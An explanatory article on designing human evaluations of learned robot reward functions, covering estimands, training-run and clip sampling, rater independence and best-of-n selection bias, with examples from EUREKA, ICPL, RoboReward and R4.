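# Statistical design of human evaluations of learned reward functions in robot learning

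## Learned reward functions and why people judge them

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. A reward function returns a number for what the robot did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the sum of these numbers over time. Engineers used to write reward functions by hand, and many still do. A learned reward function is one that researchers fit to data or have an AI model write. Its developers want to know whether robots trained on it behave as people want. A common check is to show people videos of the robot and ask which behaviour they prefer, without telling them which reward function was used to train the robot in each video. Such a study can go wrong in the same ways as an experiment in medicine or psychology. It can also go wrong in ways specific to robot learning, because several steps separate the reward function from the video.

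### A humanoid learns to run

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. The system is old by now, but one of its tasks is simple enough to follow from end to end: a humanoid has to "run as fast as possible". At each time step the simulator reports the state of the body as 108 numbers (velocities, joint positions, contact forces and so on), and the robot's controller returns an action of 21 numbers. One of the rewards that GPT-4 wrote for this task was

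$$R = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

where $v$ is the forward velocity and $h$ the height of the torso. It pays for moving fast and for standing tall. During training the velocity term climbed from about 1 to about 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3 throughout. In practice, then, this reward paid for speed and almost nothing else.

The rule by which the robot chooses its actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

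$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. We take an expectation because the policy and the simulated world are both partly random.

A training run is one complete search for such a policy. It starts from random settings and uses partly random experience, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices in both. With the same reward but a different seed, the humanoid may learn a different gait. Ma and colleagues gave each candidate reward a single run while GPT-4 was still searching for rewards, which saved computation but made the scores noisier. They gave the final rewards five runs each and averaged the results.

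After training, somebody puts the humanoid at a starting position and lets the policy control it for a while, which is called a rollout. A clip is a video of all or part of a rollout. A rater is a person who watches clips, and a judgement is the rater's answer about one clip or a pair of clips.

### How researchers obtain reward functions now

Demonstrations are the oldest source of learned rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person shows the robot what to do, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highly. In the version that Yu and colleagues take as their main example, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward, $p(\tau) = \exp(R(\tau))/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Many different rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, so the method needs a further assumption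 to choose among them. Recent versions start from video. *CoRe* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Chen and Gombolay in which a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, picks out the relevant visual features before inverse reinforcement learning turns them into a reward.

Researchers can also learn a reward function from preferences. A person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the researchers fit a function that gives the preferred one a higher score. A vision-language model now often takes the person's place. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reviews a comparison of several ways to obtain rewards from such large pretrained models. Learning from the model's preferences performed best, but the resulting rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

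Other groups skip the comparison and have a model score the video directly. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that watch a whole attempt at a task and grade its progress from 1 to 5, and built a benchmark for such models. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, work from individual frames. They trained three versions of one vision-language model: one estimates progress in steps of a tenth, another decides whether the task is complete, and the third compares the current frame with an earlier one and picks the frame closer to the goal. They label the training data by time, treating later frames of a successful video as further along than earlier ones. This takes little effort and is probably about right for a clean demonstration, but it is less obviously right for a video in which the robot fumbles and starts again.

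Finally, some methods, such as EUREKA, write the reward as code. As *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes it, a language model receives a goal and some information about the environment and returns a program that computes the reward of each state. *CoRe* notes that these methods are limited in practice because they often need access to the simulator's entire code.

A learned reward, whatever its origin, needs a baseline for comparison. *RDA* (2026), which presents a language-model agent for reward design, uses two: a bare success signal (1 if the robot completes the task, 0 otherwise) and the detailed rewards that the benchmarks' developers wrote by hand. It treats the handwritten rewards as the strong baseline, but they may be weaker than they look. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that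 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a simple grid world, and 53% produced one whose best policy departed significantly from what the expert had intended. A learned reward can therefore beat an expert's reward and still produce rather poor behaviour.

### Why a metric may not settle the matter

Comparing two reward functions numerically requires a separate metric, because each reward has its own scale and a policy trained on one reward has an unfair advantage when scored with that same reward. For the humanoid, Ma and colleagues used speed, measured as the change in distance from one time step to the next.

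Ma and colleagues let a person comment on the humanoid's behaviour and had GPT-4 revise the reward after each comment, which showed what speed leaves out. The first version rewarded forward velocity and penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling, and the humanoid learned to travel in squat jumps. GPT-4 then added a bonus for moving the legs alternately, which produced a duck walk with the torso close to the ground. After a further revision to favour an upright body, the humanoid hopped on one foot. All of these gaits cover ground, so a metric that measures only distance covered does not penalise them. When Ma and colleagues later showed the fastest gait and a slower, steadier one to people outside the project, most preferred the slower one.

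Other tasks have no metric. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) studied simulated driving, where people recognise good behaviour but cannot spell out what makes it good. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which anyone who could write a sound measure of driving quality could write a sound reward about as easily.

Learned reward functions do not always need human raters, because for many tasks success is easy to check even though a usable reward is hard to write. One of the EUREKA tasks is to open a cabinet door, and its metric checks only whether the door has passed a certain point. A robot can hardly learn from that metric alone, since it almost never opens the door that far at the start, but the metric is a good test of whether the robot has learned. If only opening the door matters, a panel of raters just adds cost and noise. Raters are needed when it also matters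 how the robot performs the task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that people often care about this as well as whether the robot finishes.

### The reward design problem

There is a standard way to state all this formally. It goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Qian and colleagues give a current version. A reward design problem is a tuple

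$$P = (M, \mathcal{R}, A_M, F).$$

$M$ is the world model: the possible states and actions and how the one leads to the other (here, the simulator with the humanoid in it). $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. $A_M$ is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward $r$ and returns a policy. $F$ is the fitness function, which takes a policy and returns a number that expresses how good it is. The problem is to find

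$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} F(A_M(r)),$$

the reward whose policy has the highest fitness.

The definition separates reward from fitness, and the two need not look alike. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature in a small grid, whose fitness went up by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely hunger-based reward also penalised thirst. The reward is used to train the agent and the fitness function to evaluate it, so the best available reward may look nothing like the goal. Raters therefore have to see what the robot does after training on a reward function, and it makes little sense to ask them whether the function itself looks sensible.

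$F$ has one more property that matters here. The designer can reach it only through queries: one may submit a policy and receive a score, but one may not look inside. This describes people well. Nobody can extract from a rater the formula for a natural running gait, though anyone can show the rater a gait and ask. Qian and colleagues remark that in much recent work a human, or an oracle in the human's place, serves as the fitness function, sometimes without the work saying so. Hazra and colleagues do say so. They write the objective over rollouts,

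$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta_{\pi(R)}}\left[F(\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is one rollout drawn from all those that the policy $\pi(R)$ might produce. They obtained $F$ by showing people pairs of video segments, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and asking which was better.

### From the reward to the judgement

The expectation in that formula is an average over everything that could have happened. A study sees only a sample of it, at the end of a chain:

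**reward function → training run → policy → rollout → clip → judgement**

Chance affects every step between the reward function and the rating. The result of training with a given reward depends on the random seed. Each training run saves several slightly different versions of the policy, and someone has to choose which one to film. The policy's rollouts vary with the starting position and with randomness in its actions. A clip may or may not include the moment when the humanoid stumbles. Raters disagree with one another, and occasionally a rater judges the same clip differently on a second viewing.

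If the study compares methods for producing rewards, the methods themselves are an earlier source of randomness. GPT-4 can answer the same request with a different program each time. Ma and colleagues ran their search five times on each task so that a poor set of first guesses would not hold the method back, and they usually scored the method by the best of the five runs. That score reflects what the method can achieve, which may be better than a single search typically yields.

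The experimenter's choice of learning algorithm also affects the outcome. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by the performance of the resulting policies, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. The claim that one reward function is better than another is therefore relative to a particular algorithm and its settings.

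Studies that compare a learned reward with a baseline usually estimate the win rate, which is the share of paired judgements that favour the learned reward. A win rate of 50% means no preference. The true win rate is the one researchers would get if they could repeat the whole process indefinitely, and statistical analysis estimates how far the observed rate might be from it.

### The statistical terms, with a coin

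Suppose that someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. Is the coin biased?

The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 11 have nine or ten heads and another 11 have nine or ten tails, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 2%. People often mistake this for the probability that the coin is fair, but computing that would require knowing how common biased coins are.

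By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Nine heads pass this test. Eight do not, since their p-value is 11%. A false positive occurs when the coin is fair and the test calls it biased, which under this rule happens in about 2% of experiments. (The rate falls short of 5% because heads come in whole numbers.)

More usefully, a confidence interval gives the range of coins that could plausibly have produced this result. For nine heads in ten flips, the 95% interval for the probability of heads runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. It is called a 95% interval because, over many experiments, at least 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Here the interval excludes a fair coin, but the bias could be slight or nearly total.

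Now suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ten tosses will produce a result extreme enough to reject fairness only about 15% of the time. This is the experiment's power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The other 85% of the time, the experiment misses the bias, which is called a false negative. With fifty tosses, the power rises to 78%. A small experiment that finds no bias is therefore only weak evidence that the coin is fair.

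In the robot case, heads means that a rater prefers the clip from the learned reward, and the null hypothesis is a win rate of 50%. The arithmetic stays the same as long as the judgements are as independent as coin tosses, but often they are not. If fifty raters watch the same two clips, they may well answer independently of one another. But each reward went through only one training run and one rollout, and all fifty answers depend on how those turned out, so they can't be counted as fifty independent tosses.

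## Deciding what the raters will judge

Fifty raters who watch the same two clips can show precisely how often people prefer one clip to the other, but researchers usually want to know something broader. Statisticians call the quantity a study is meant to estimate its estimand. It is useful to write the estimand down before filming a robot, because "human evaluation" can refer to three designs with different estimands. In a policy comparison, raters compare robots trained on different reward functions. In a label-agreement study, people label a fixed set of clips and the researchers check how well each reward function reproduces the labels, without training a robot. In a teach-and-judge study, each participant teaches the robot by two methods and then judges the two results.

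### Comparing trained policies

For a policy comparison, researchers train some policies on the learned reward function $R_L$ and others on the baseline $R_B$, and raters choose between clips of the two. Write $A_h(R, s)$ for the policy that learning algorithm $A$ produces from reward $R$ and seed $s$ under settings $h$ (the learning rate, the length of training and so on). The estimand is the win rate

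$$W_{A,h} = \Pr(\text{the rater prefers } c_L \text{ to } c_B),$$

where $c_L$ is a clip of $A_h(R_L, s)$ and $c_B$ a clip of $A_h(R_B, s')$. The probability covers new seeds, new rollouts and new raters. It does not cover new algorithms or settings, which is why $A$ and $h$ stay in the subscript.

This design lets raters see how a reward makes a robot behave, so they can notice problems that nobody foresaw. For example, training with one of the EUREKA humanoid's rewards led to squat jumps, which raters would see in the robot's behavior.

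Its weakness is that the win rate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned reward has a win rate of 70% under one algorithm and 40% under another. Teams using different algorithms would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the learned reward is better, and each would be right about its own $W$. Booth and colleagues found little agreement between rankings of reward functions under different algorithms or settings, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

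The problem is harder to spot when the two sides differ in their settings as well as their rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, which learns a reward from ratings such as bad, neutral and good. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their total reward under the current function, and adjusts the function to shrink the squared differences between ranks and ratings. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), assigns each class an interval of total reward and pulls every clip in the class towards the middle of that interval. In one set of experiments, where feedback arrived while the simulated robot was still learning, R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own rule for choosing clips, while its competitors kept their defaults. R4 reached higher final returns on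 four of six tasks, but this result alone doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the way R4 turns ratings into rewards.

Kharyal and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on stored ratings. R4 and RbRL used the same data, training procedure and learning algorithm, and differed only in the error measure used to fit the reward. R4 learned faster or ended with better performance on all three tasks. The researchers also tested R4 without its special timetable and clip selection on three of the earlier tasks, and it did about as well on two of them. A program produced all these ratings, but the same controls would work with human raters.

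Identical settings can be unfair, however. When Kharyal and colleagues gave the competing methods R4's timetable, those methods performed worse, so the published comparison uses each method in its strongest configuration. Whether to use identical settings depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that one reward function is better than another should hold the algorithm and settings fixed, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second algorithm. With five seeds, comparing two rewards under two algorithms takes 20 training runs and gives one win rate per algorithm. Researchers should report both win rates, because averaging, say, 70% and 40% would hide the difference between the algorithms. Researchers who claim that a whole method works better in practice should tune each side with equal effort and attribute the result to the method as a whole.

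### Scoring reward functions on fixed clips

A label-agreement study avoids this problem because it involves no training of robots. People judge a collection of clips once, and researchers compute each reward function's scores on the same clips. For paired judgements the estimand is

$$L_D(R) = \Pr(R \text{ gives the higher total to the clip that the rater preferred}),$$

for a pair drawn from the clip collection $D$. If people have judged 200 pairs, and the learned reward matches 156 of their answers and the baseline 140, the agreement is 78% against 70%. Both rewards face the same labels, so the comparison calls for a paired test, and raters who contradict themselves put even a perfect reward's agreement below 100%.

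When the labels are grades, researchers often report the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|g_1 - y_1| + |g_2 - y_2| + \dots + |g_n - y_n|}{n},$$

for $n$ clips, with $g_k$ the reward model's grade for clip $k$ and $y_k$ the human label. This can rank reward functions differently from agreement on pairs. Take four clips with the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another grades them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both have an MAE of 1. The first still puts all six pairs in the right order. If the robot receives the grade at the end of each attempt and all attempts last equally long, the extra point makes no difference to what it should do. The second model gets two of the six pairs wrong.

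Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models from 2025 in this way. Each of the 2,831 examples in their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, combines a video of a real robot with an instruction and a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the videos come from collections of successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures. They either kept the instruction and cut the video short, or kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini helped write the new instructions and checked the grades against a written rubric.

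One annotator then reviewed each example, seeing the video, the instruction, the rubric, the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's written reasons for it. The annotator accepted or rejected the grade, and Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples. This catches gross mistakes with little effort, but it does not produce independent human judgements. Someone who has just read a plausible argument for a 4 may well accept it, even if they would have chosen a 3 unprompted. Using one annotator per example also makes it impossible to measure how far people agree, and discarding the rejected examples probably makes the benchmark easier. Annotators could instead grade each clip before they see the proposed grade and the reasons for it, which would take a little more time.

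GPT-5 mini helped to write the answer key and was also one of the models under test, which is awkward. It came second on the benchmark as a whole, with an MAE of 0.691, just behind Lee and colleagues' own RoboReward 8B at 0.665. The open model Qwen3-VL 8B was clearly worse at 0.892. But on the part of the benchmark taken from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators scored the robots' attempts, Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, with an error of 0.847 against 0.862. The clips differ, which may explain the reversal, but it is also what one would expect if GPT-5 mini had gained from helping to write the key.

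Fixed-clip scores are useful for choosing a reward only if they predict how well robots perform after training with it. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks. They took one reward model at several stages of its training, together with the original model, and measured each version's error on held-out episodes. Then they trained robots with each version until performance levelled off. The correlation between reward model accuracy and robot performance was 0.83.

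They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They compared rewards from their own model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Gemini had the larger benchmark error of the two models (0.906). The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
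|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

This is decent evidence that fixed-clip accuracy matters, though it comes from the developers of the benchmark. The simulated test included models ranging from off-the-shelf to fully trained, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. That correlation is weaker evidence about how two good rewards of similar accuracy would compare. The real-robot test included only two learned rewards, whose order would match the benchmark half the time by chance. Both tests measured task success, and in the simulated one the labels came from the simulator rather than from people. It remains an open question whether a reward's agreement with people about style predicts which robot they will prefer.

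The most serious weakness of the design is that a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well, and it can find behaviour that the reward model misjudges. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the gripper only holds the monkey above the towel, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives the attempt a 5. Suppose that a reward model misjudges only this kind of hovering, which makes up 2% of a fixed clip set, so the model is right on 98% of clips. If hovering is easier than putting the monkey down, training may produce a robot that hovers on nearly every attempt, and the same reward model would be wrong on almost all of that robot's clips. The researchers have measured $L_D(R)$, but they needed $L_{D(R)}(R)$, where $D(R)$ stands for the clips that policies trained on $R$ produce. They can train a few policies and have people label those clips too, though this gives up some of the savings.

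Even without such exploitation, the score depends heavily on the choice of clips. When Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller version of their model without the manufactured failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on the RoboArena clips, which contain natural failures, barely changed, going from 0.806 to 0.797. Anyone who had tested only on RoboArena would have concluded that training on the manufactured failures didn't help.

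An average error can hide poor performance on rare events. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduce 3,156 robot recordings annotated with task stages and with mistakes such as dropped objects. They use the annotations to construct a target value for progress that rises during normal work and falls during a mistake. In the parcel-handling recordings, mistakes take up 461 frames, compared with 584,348 frames that have stage annotations, or about 0.08%. A progress model could miss every mistake with little effect on its average error over those frames. Researchers who care about mistakes should therefore score them separately.

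An older study used clips even further from the intended use. In *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, Kingsford (2022) built a reward for social robots from people's facial expressions and tone of voice. He tested it on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube searches for terms such as "debate" and "interview". The reward had a correlation of 0.491 with human labels for how desirable it would have been for a robot to cause each scene. The clips showed people interacting with other people, so this result is only limited evidence of how the reward would work with a robot in the room. Kingsford also described a test with real robots and participants unaware that their reactions were being observed, but COVID restrictions prevented it.

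### Letting each participant teach and judge

Some methods learn a reward from one person, for that person, and then the natural judge is the person who did the teaching. In a teach-and-judge study, participant $p$ teaches the robot by two methods, which yields two personal reward functions, $\hat{R}_1^{(p)}$ and $\hat{R}_2^{(p)}$. The researchers train a policy on each, and $p$ compares the results. The estimand is

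$$T_{A,h} = \Pr\left(p \text{ prefers } A_h(\hat{R}_1^{(p)}, s) \text{ to } A_h(\hat{R}_2^{(p)}, s')\right)$$

for a participant drawn from the intended users. It compares two ways of teaching. No single reward function wins, because every participant produces a different pair.

Checking whether the robot reproduces what the participant demonstrated is not enough, because people don't always want a robot to act as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A reward that captured their demonstrations perfectly would disappoint them, and researchers would find this out only by asking them about the car's driving.

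Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, ran an early study of this kind. Fifteen participants taught a Fetch mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. With one system, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and inverse reinforcement learning turned these into a reward. With the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which motions they preferred. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system, and they counterbalanced which system participants used first.

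The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and had the physical robot perform three motions per system, in scenes that differed from the training scene. Participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that the robot had accomplished the task, that it had done what they wanted, that the system had made training easy, and that they would use it again. Finally, participants said which robot had done better and which system they would choose for a similar task. They favored DemPref on both questions (p = 0.020 each). The ratings for ease of training did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). Several participants complained about the wait for DemPref's questions, which took about 45 seconds each to generate, or about eleven minutes in total.

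The size of the difference surprised Palan and colleagues. In many cases the robot trained from demonstrations alone did not even reach for the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and the robot kept away because the block was closer to it in one of the two test scenes than in training. If they had tested only in the training scene, participants might have seen a much smaller difference. The win rate in such a study therefore depends on the test scenes, so researchers should choose scenes that resemble the places where people will use the robot.

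The drawback of this design is that participants both teach the robot and judge it. Palan and colleagues describe no blinding, and participants could hardly have been blind, since they rated each system's ease of use as well as its robot's behaviour. Someone who struggled with the keyboard may rate the resulting robot more harshly, or more leniently because of the work they put in. The ratings don't separate these effects from the quality of the behaviour.

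One remedy is to ask about the teaching first and show the two robots later under neutral names. Another is to add outside raters. In the DemPref study everybody had the same goal, so outsiders could have judged the motions as well as the participants. When preferences are personal, outsiders would have to know what the participant wanted, and even then they might get it wrong.

Researchers can also use human feedback to learn the reward and then evaluate the result with a metric. Kharyal and colleagues, who also ran experiments with simulated ratings, had eight people rate clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged hopper, or both. They fitted rewards to each person's ratings with R4 and with RbRL, trained policies on those rewards, and scored the policies by environment return, the total of the simulator's built-in reward. R4 did better on both tasks. On the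 hopper, its mean final return was 1,410, compared with 724 for RbRL (p = 0.0055).

The study shows that R4 recovers more of the built-in objective from human ratings, but not that the raters would prefer the resulting robots, because the eight participants never judged them. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, which Kharyal and colleagues take as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the built-in reward misses. If so, environment return does not measure whether a method has learned those preferences. A short final session in which each participant compared the two policies trained on their own ratings would have directly tested which one they preferred.

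In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told participants which preferences to express. Their method generates new scenes so that each question reveals more about the reward. Twenty-five people answered questions from CRED and two other methods. Participants were told to favour motions that kept a cup of coffee away from electronics in one task and delivery routes that avoided asphalt in another. The researchers turned these instructions into a reference reward and measured how well each learned reward correlated with it. On the delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for a method that generated random motions in random scenes. That method had been competitive on the same task with simulated users, but real people found its questions harder to interpret.

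Such a study needs no trained policies for its main result, and it has a known right answer. Its drawback is that answers based on a participant's own taste count as errors. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers may have been people who did not follow the instructions. In a teach-and-judge study, those people would have been treated as having different preferences. Participants in the CRED study also reported their mental workload and how easy the choices were, but these ratings measure the teaching rather than the robot's behaviour.

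### Choosing a design

The research question comes first, since no budget makes one estimand answer for another.

| Question | Design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer robots trained on this reward to robots trained on the baseline? | Policy comparison | Several training runs per reward, then raters |
| Which of many candidate rewards are worth training on? | Label agreement | One set of labelled clips |
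| Does this method give users the behaviour they want? | Teach-and-judge | A teaching session, two or more training runs and a judging session per participant |
| Does this method recover a known objective from human input? | People teach, a metric judges | A teaching session per participant, and training runs if the metric scores policies |

With personal rewards, the number of training runs grows with the number of participants. In R4's human study, seven people rated clips for one task and six for the other. With five runs per person for each of two methods, that makes 130 training runs. This is feasible for small simulated robots, but probably not for a physical arm that has to practise each policy in real time. A laboratory with such an arm can use fewer participants, or train in simulation and show only the final behaviour on the real robot, as Palan and colleagues did.

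For a reward function meant for everyone, combining the two cheaper designs often makes sense. Suppose a team has ten candidate rewards and a baseline and wants five training runs for each. Training on all of them takes 55 runs. If the team first scores the candidates on labelled clips and keeps the best three, it needs only 20 runs, and the raters have far fewer policies to compare. The team should keep more than one candidate because even a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 30% of the variation in robot performance unexplained, and when candidates have similar scores, label agreement may be a poor guide to which one will train the better robot. A team that cannot do any training runs can still publish label agreement, as long as it claims only that the reward function reproduces people's judgements of those clips.

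## Choosing the training runs and the video clips

Raters in a policy comparison see only a few of the clips that policies trained on the two rewards could have produced, and the choice of clips can determine the result before anyone rates them.

### Twenty votes on one pair of videos

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write reward functions, much as EUREKA does, but used a person's choices to guide it. The model writes six rewards for a task, and the researchers train a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model gets the rewards for those two policies back, labelled as a good and a bad example, and writes six more. After the last round, the person picks a favourite from the winners of all the rounds.

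One of the ICPL tasks was to make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human", which has no obvious metric. Twenty volunteers watched two videos in random order, one from ICPL and one from OpenLoop, a baseline that used the same language model without any feedback. Seventeen preferred the ICPL jump.

If the votes were independent coin tosses, this would be a strong result, with a p-value of about 0.3% and a 95% interval from 62% to 97%. But all 20 volunteers watched the same two videos, so the interval applies only to that pair. Over all the jumps that the two methods might produce, ICPL's win rate could be 85% or 55%.

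A study with one training run per reward can find a significant difference between two equally good rewards. Suppose that with either reward, half of all training runs end in a smooth gait and half in a clumsy one. Half of such studies will then compare a smooth gait with a clumsy one. If 90% of people prefer the smooth gait, 20 raters will almost always produce a significant result in those studies. The false positive rate would therefore be about 50%, although the test is supposed to keep it to at most 5%.

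The error rate falls back below 5% without adding raters if each of the 20 raters judges a different pair of clips and every clip comes from a new training run, because the judgements are then independent. This takes 20 training runs per reward, which is often too many. Most studies will have to use a few runs, with several clips from each, and an analysis that accounts for the clustering by run.

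### Deciding what to repeat

A result generalises only over what the researchers sampled. They can repeat each step between the method and the judgement separately, and repeating a step extends the result to the variation in that step.

| What the researchers repeat | What the result then covers |
|---|---|
| Raters, on the same clips | What people think of those clips |
| Excerpts from the same rollout | What people think of that rollout |
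| Rollouts from different starting states | How this policy behaves in general |
| Training runs with the same reward | What this reward tends to produce |
| Whole searches for a reward | What this method tends to produce |

An experiment needs to repeat only the steps that its claim generalizes over. A company that wants to know whether customers will like the policy it is about to ship needs one training run and many rollouts. Researchers who publish a particular reward function need several training runs, but they don't need to generate the reward again. If they claim that their method generates better rewards than another method, they need to run both methods several times from the start.

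That last step takes a lot of time for ICPL. Every round involves new training, so one search took two to three days, and a volunteer had to come back for each round. Two volunteers worked on the jumping task. The final vote used a single pair, which is understandable given the time each search took.

One of ICPL's running trials, in which a humanoid had to run as fast as possible, shows how much trained policies can vary. The six rewards of the first round led to policies with speed scores of 0.192, 0.593, 2.517, 2.744, 4.520 and 5.937. The two slowest robots mostly spun around. All six rewards came from the same model and the same prompt, yet the best score is about 30 times the worst. Each reward had only one training run, so these scores can't show whether the fastest robot had a better reward or a luckier run. Training each reward three times would take 18 runs and would separate the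 two explanations, since any spread among runs of the same reward must come from training.

Rollouts of a single policy can also differ considerably. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) evaluated policies trained to imitate people on real robot arms. In one task, the arm pushed a bowl of fake fruit across a table. One policy's rollouts ranged from -2.72 to -11.13 on a standard measure of smoothness, where values closer to zero mean smoother motion. The smoothest and least smooth rollouts both succeeded, but raters may well prefer one to the other, and a study with one clip per policy would show only one of them.

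### Comparing the best runs

Comparing only the best run of each method shows how the methods perform at their best, and it favours whichever method had more runs.

If the scores of $n$ independent runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the best run is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + m_n \sigma,$$

where $m_n$ depends only on the number of runs.

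| Runs $n$ | 1 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 30 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.65 |

The six running scores above have a mean of 2.75. The best is 5.94, which is 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, slightly more than the 1.27 expected for the best of six normally distributed scores.

Suppose two methods are equally good, but one team makes 16 training runs, the other makes five, and each submits its best. If the quality of runs is normally distributed, the best of the 16 will on average be 0.61 standard deviations above the best of the five. The effect on a vote can be calculated without assuming a normal distribution. All 21 runs are equally likely to be the best, so the team with 16 has the best one with probability 16/21, or 76%. If raters always prefer the better policy, that team will win 76% of such comparisons. With 150 runs against five, it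 will win 97%.

Selecting each method's best run also favours methods whose scores vary more between runs. If one method has a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, its best of five runs will average about 6.2. A method with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2 is worse on average, but its best of five will average about 6.8.

The speed scores reported for ICPL involve several maxima, one inside the other. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, the journal version of the earlier paper, explain the procedure. They measure a policy at fixed intervals during training and keep the highest value. A search consists of five rounds with six rewards each, and its task score is the highest value among those 30 rewards. They repeat the search five times and report the highest task score. The published figure is therefore the best of 150 training runs, each scored at its best moment.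 (In these experiments a program picked the good and bad examples by the task's metric, in place of a person.)

Yu and colleagues write that the score deliberately reflects the strongest candidate rather than an average run. They also compare mean task scores, and ICPL still outperforms the baselines. This check is useful, but it probably removes only part of the selection, because they define each task score as the maximum of a search.

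Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain ICPL's lead over PEBBLE, an older method that fits a reward model to preferences. On the humanoid running task, ICPL scored 9.227, while PEBBLE scored 6.162 after 15,000 simulated preference labels. PEBBLE's score was the best of only five experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.97 according to the 2024 paper. Going by the table above, if PEBBLE had also had 150 attempts, its best score would have risen by about $(2.65 - 1.16) \times 0.97 \approx 1.4$, to 7.6. This calculation is rough, because five experiments give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. OpenLoop, which had as many attempts as ICPL, scored 8.306. ICPL's lead over OpenLoop is a better estimate of what the feedback adds, and at about 0.92 it is much smaller than the lead over PEBBLE.

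### Who picked the clip, and from how many

The selection rule matters more for the jumping vote, because there is no average score to use instead. In the 2024 paper, a volunteer picked the baseline's clip as the favourite from 180 candidates (five experiments, each with six rounds of six rewards). Yu and colleagues do not say how they chose ICPL's clip if there was more than one trial. They describe the rewards from "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump", which suggests that other trials may not have done so.

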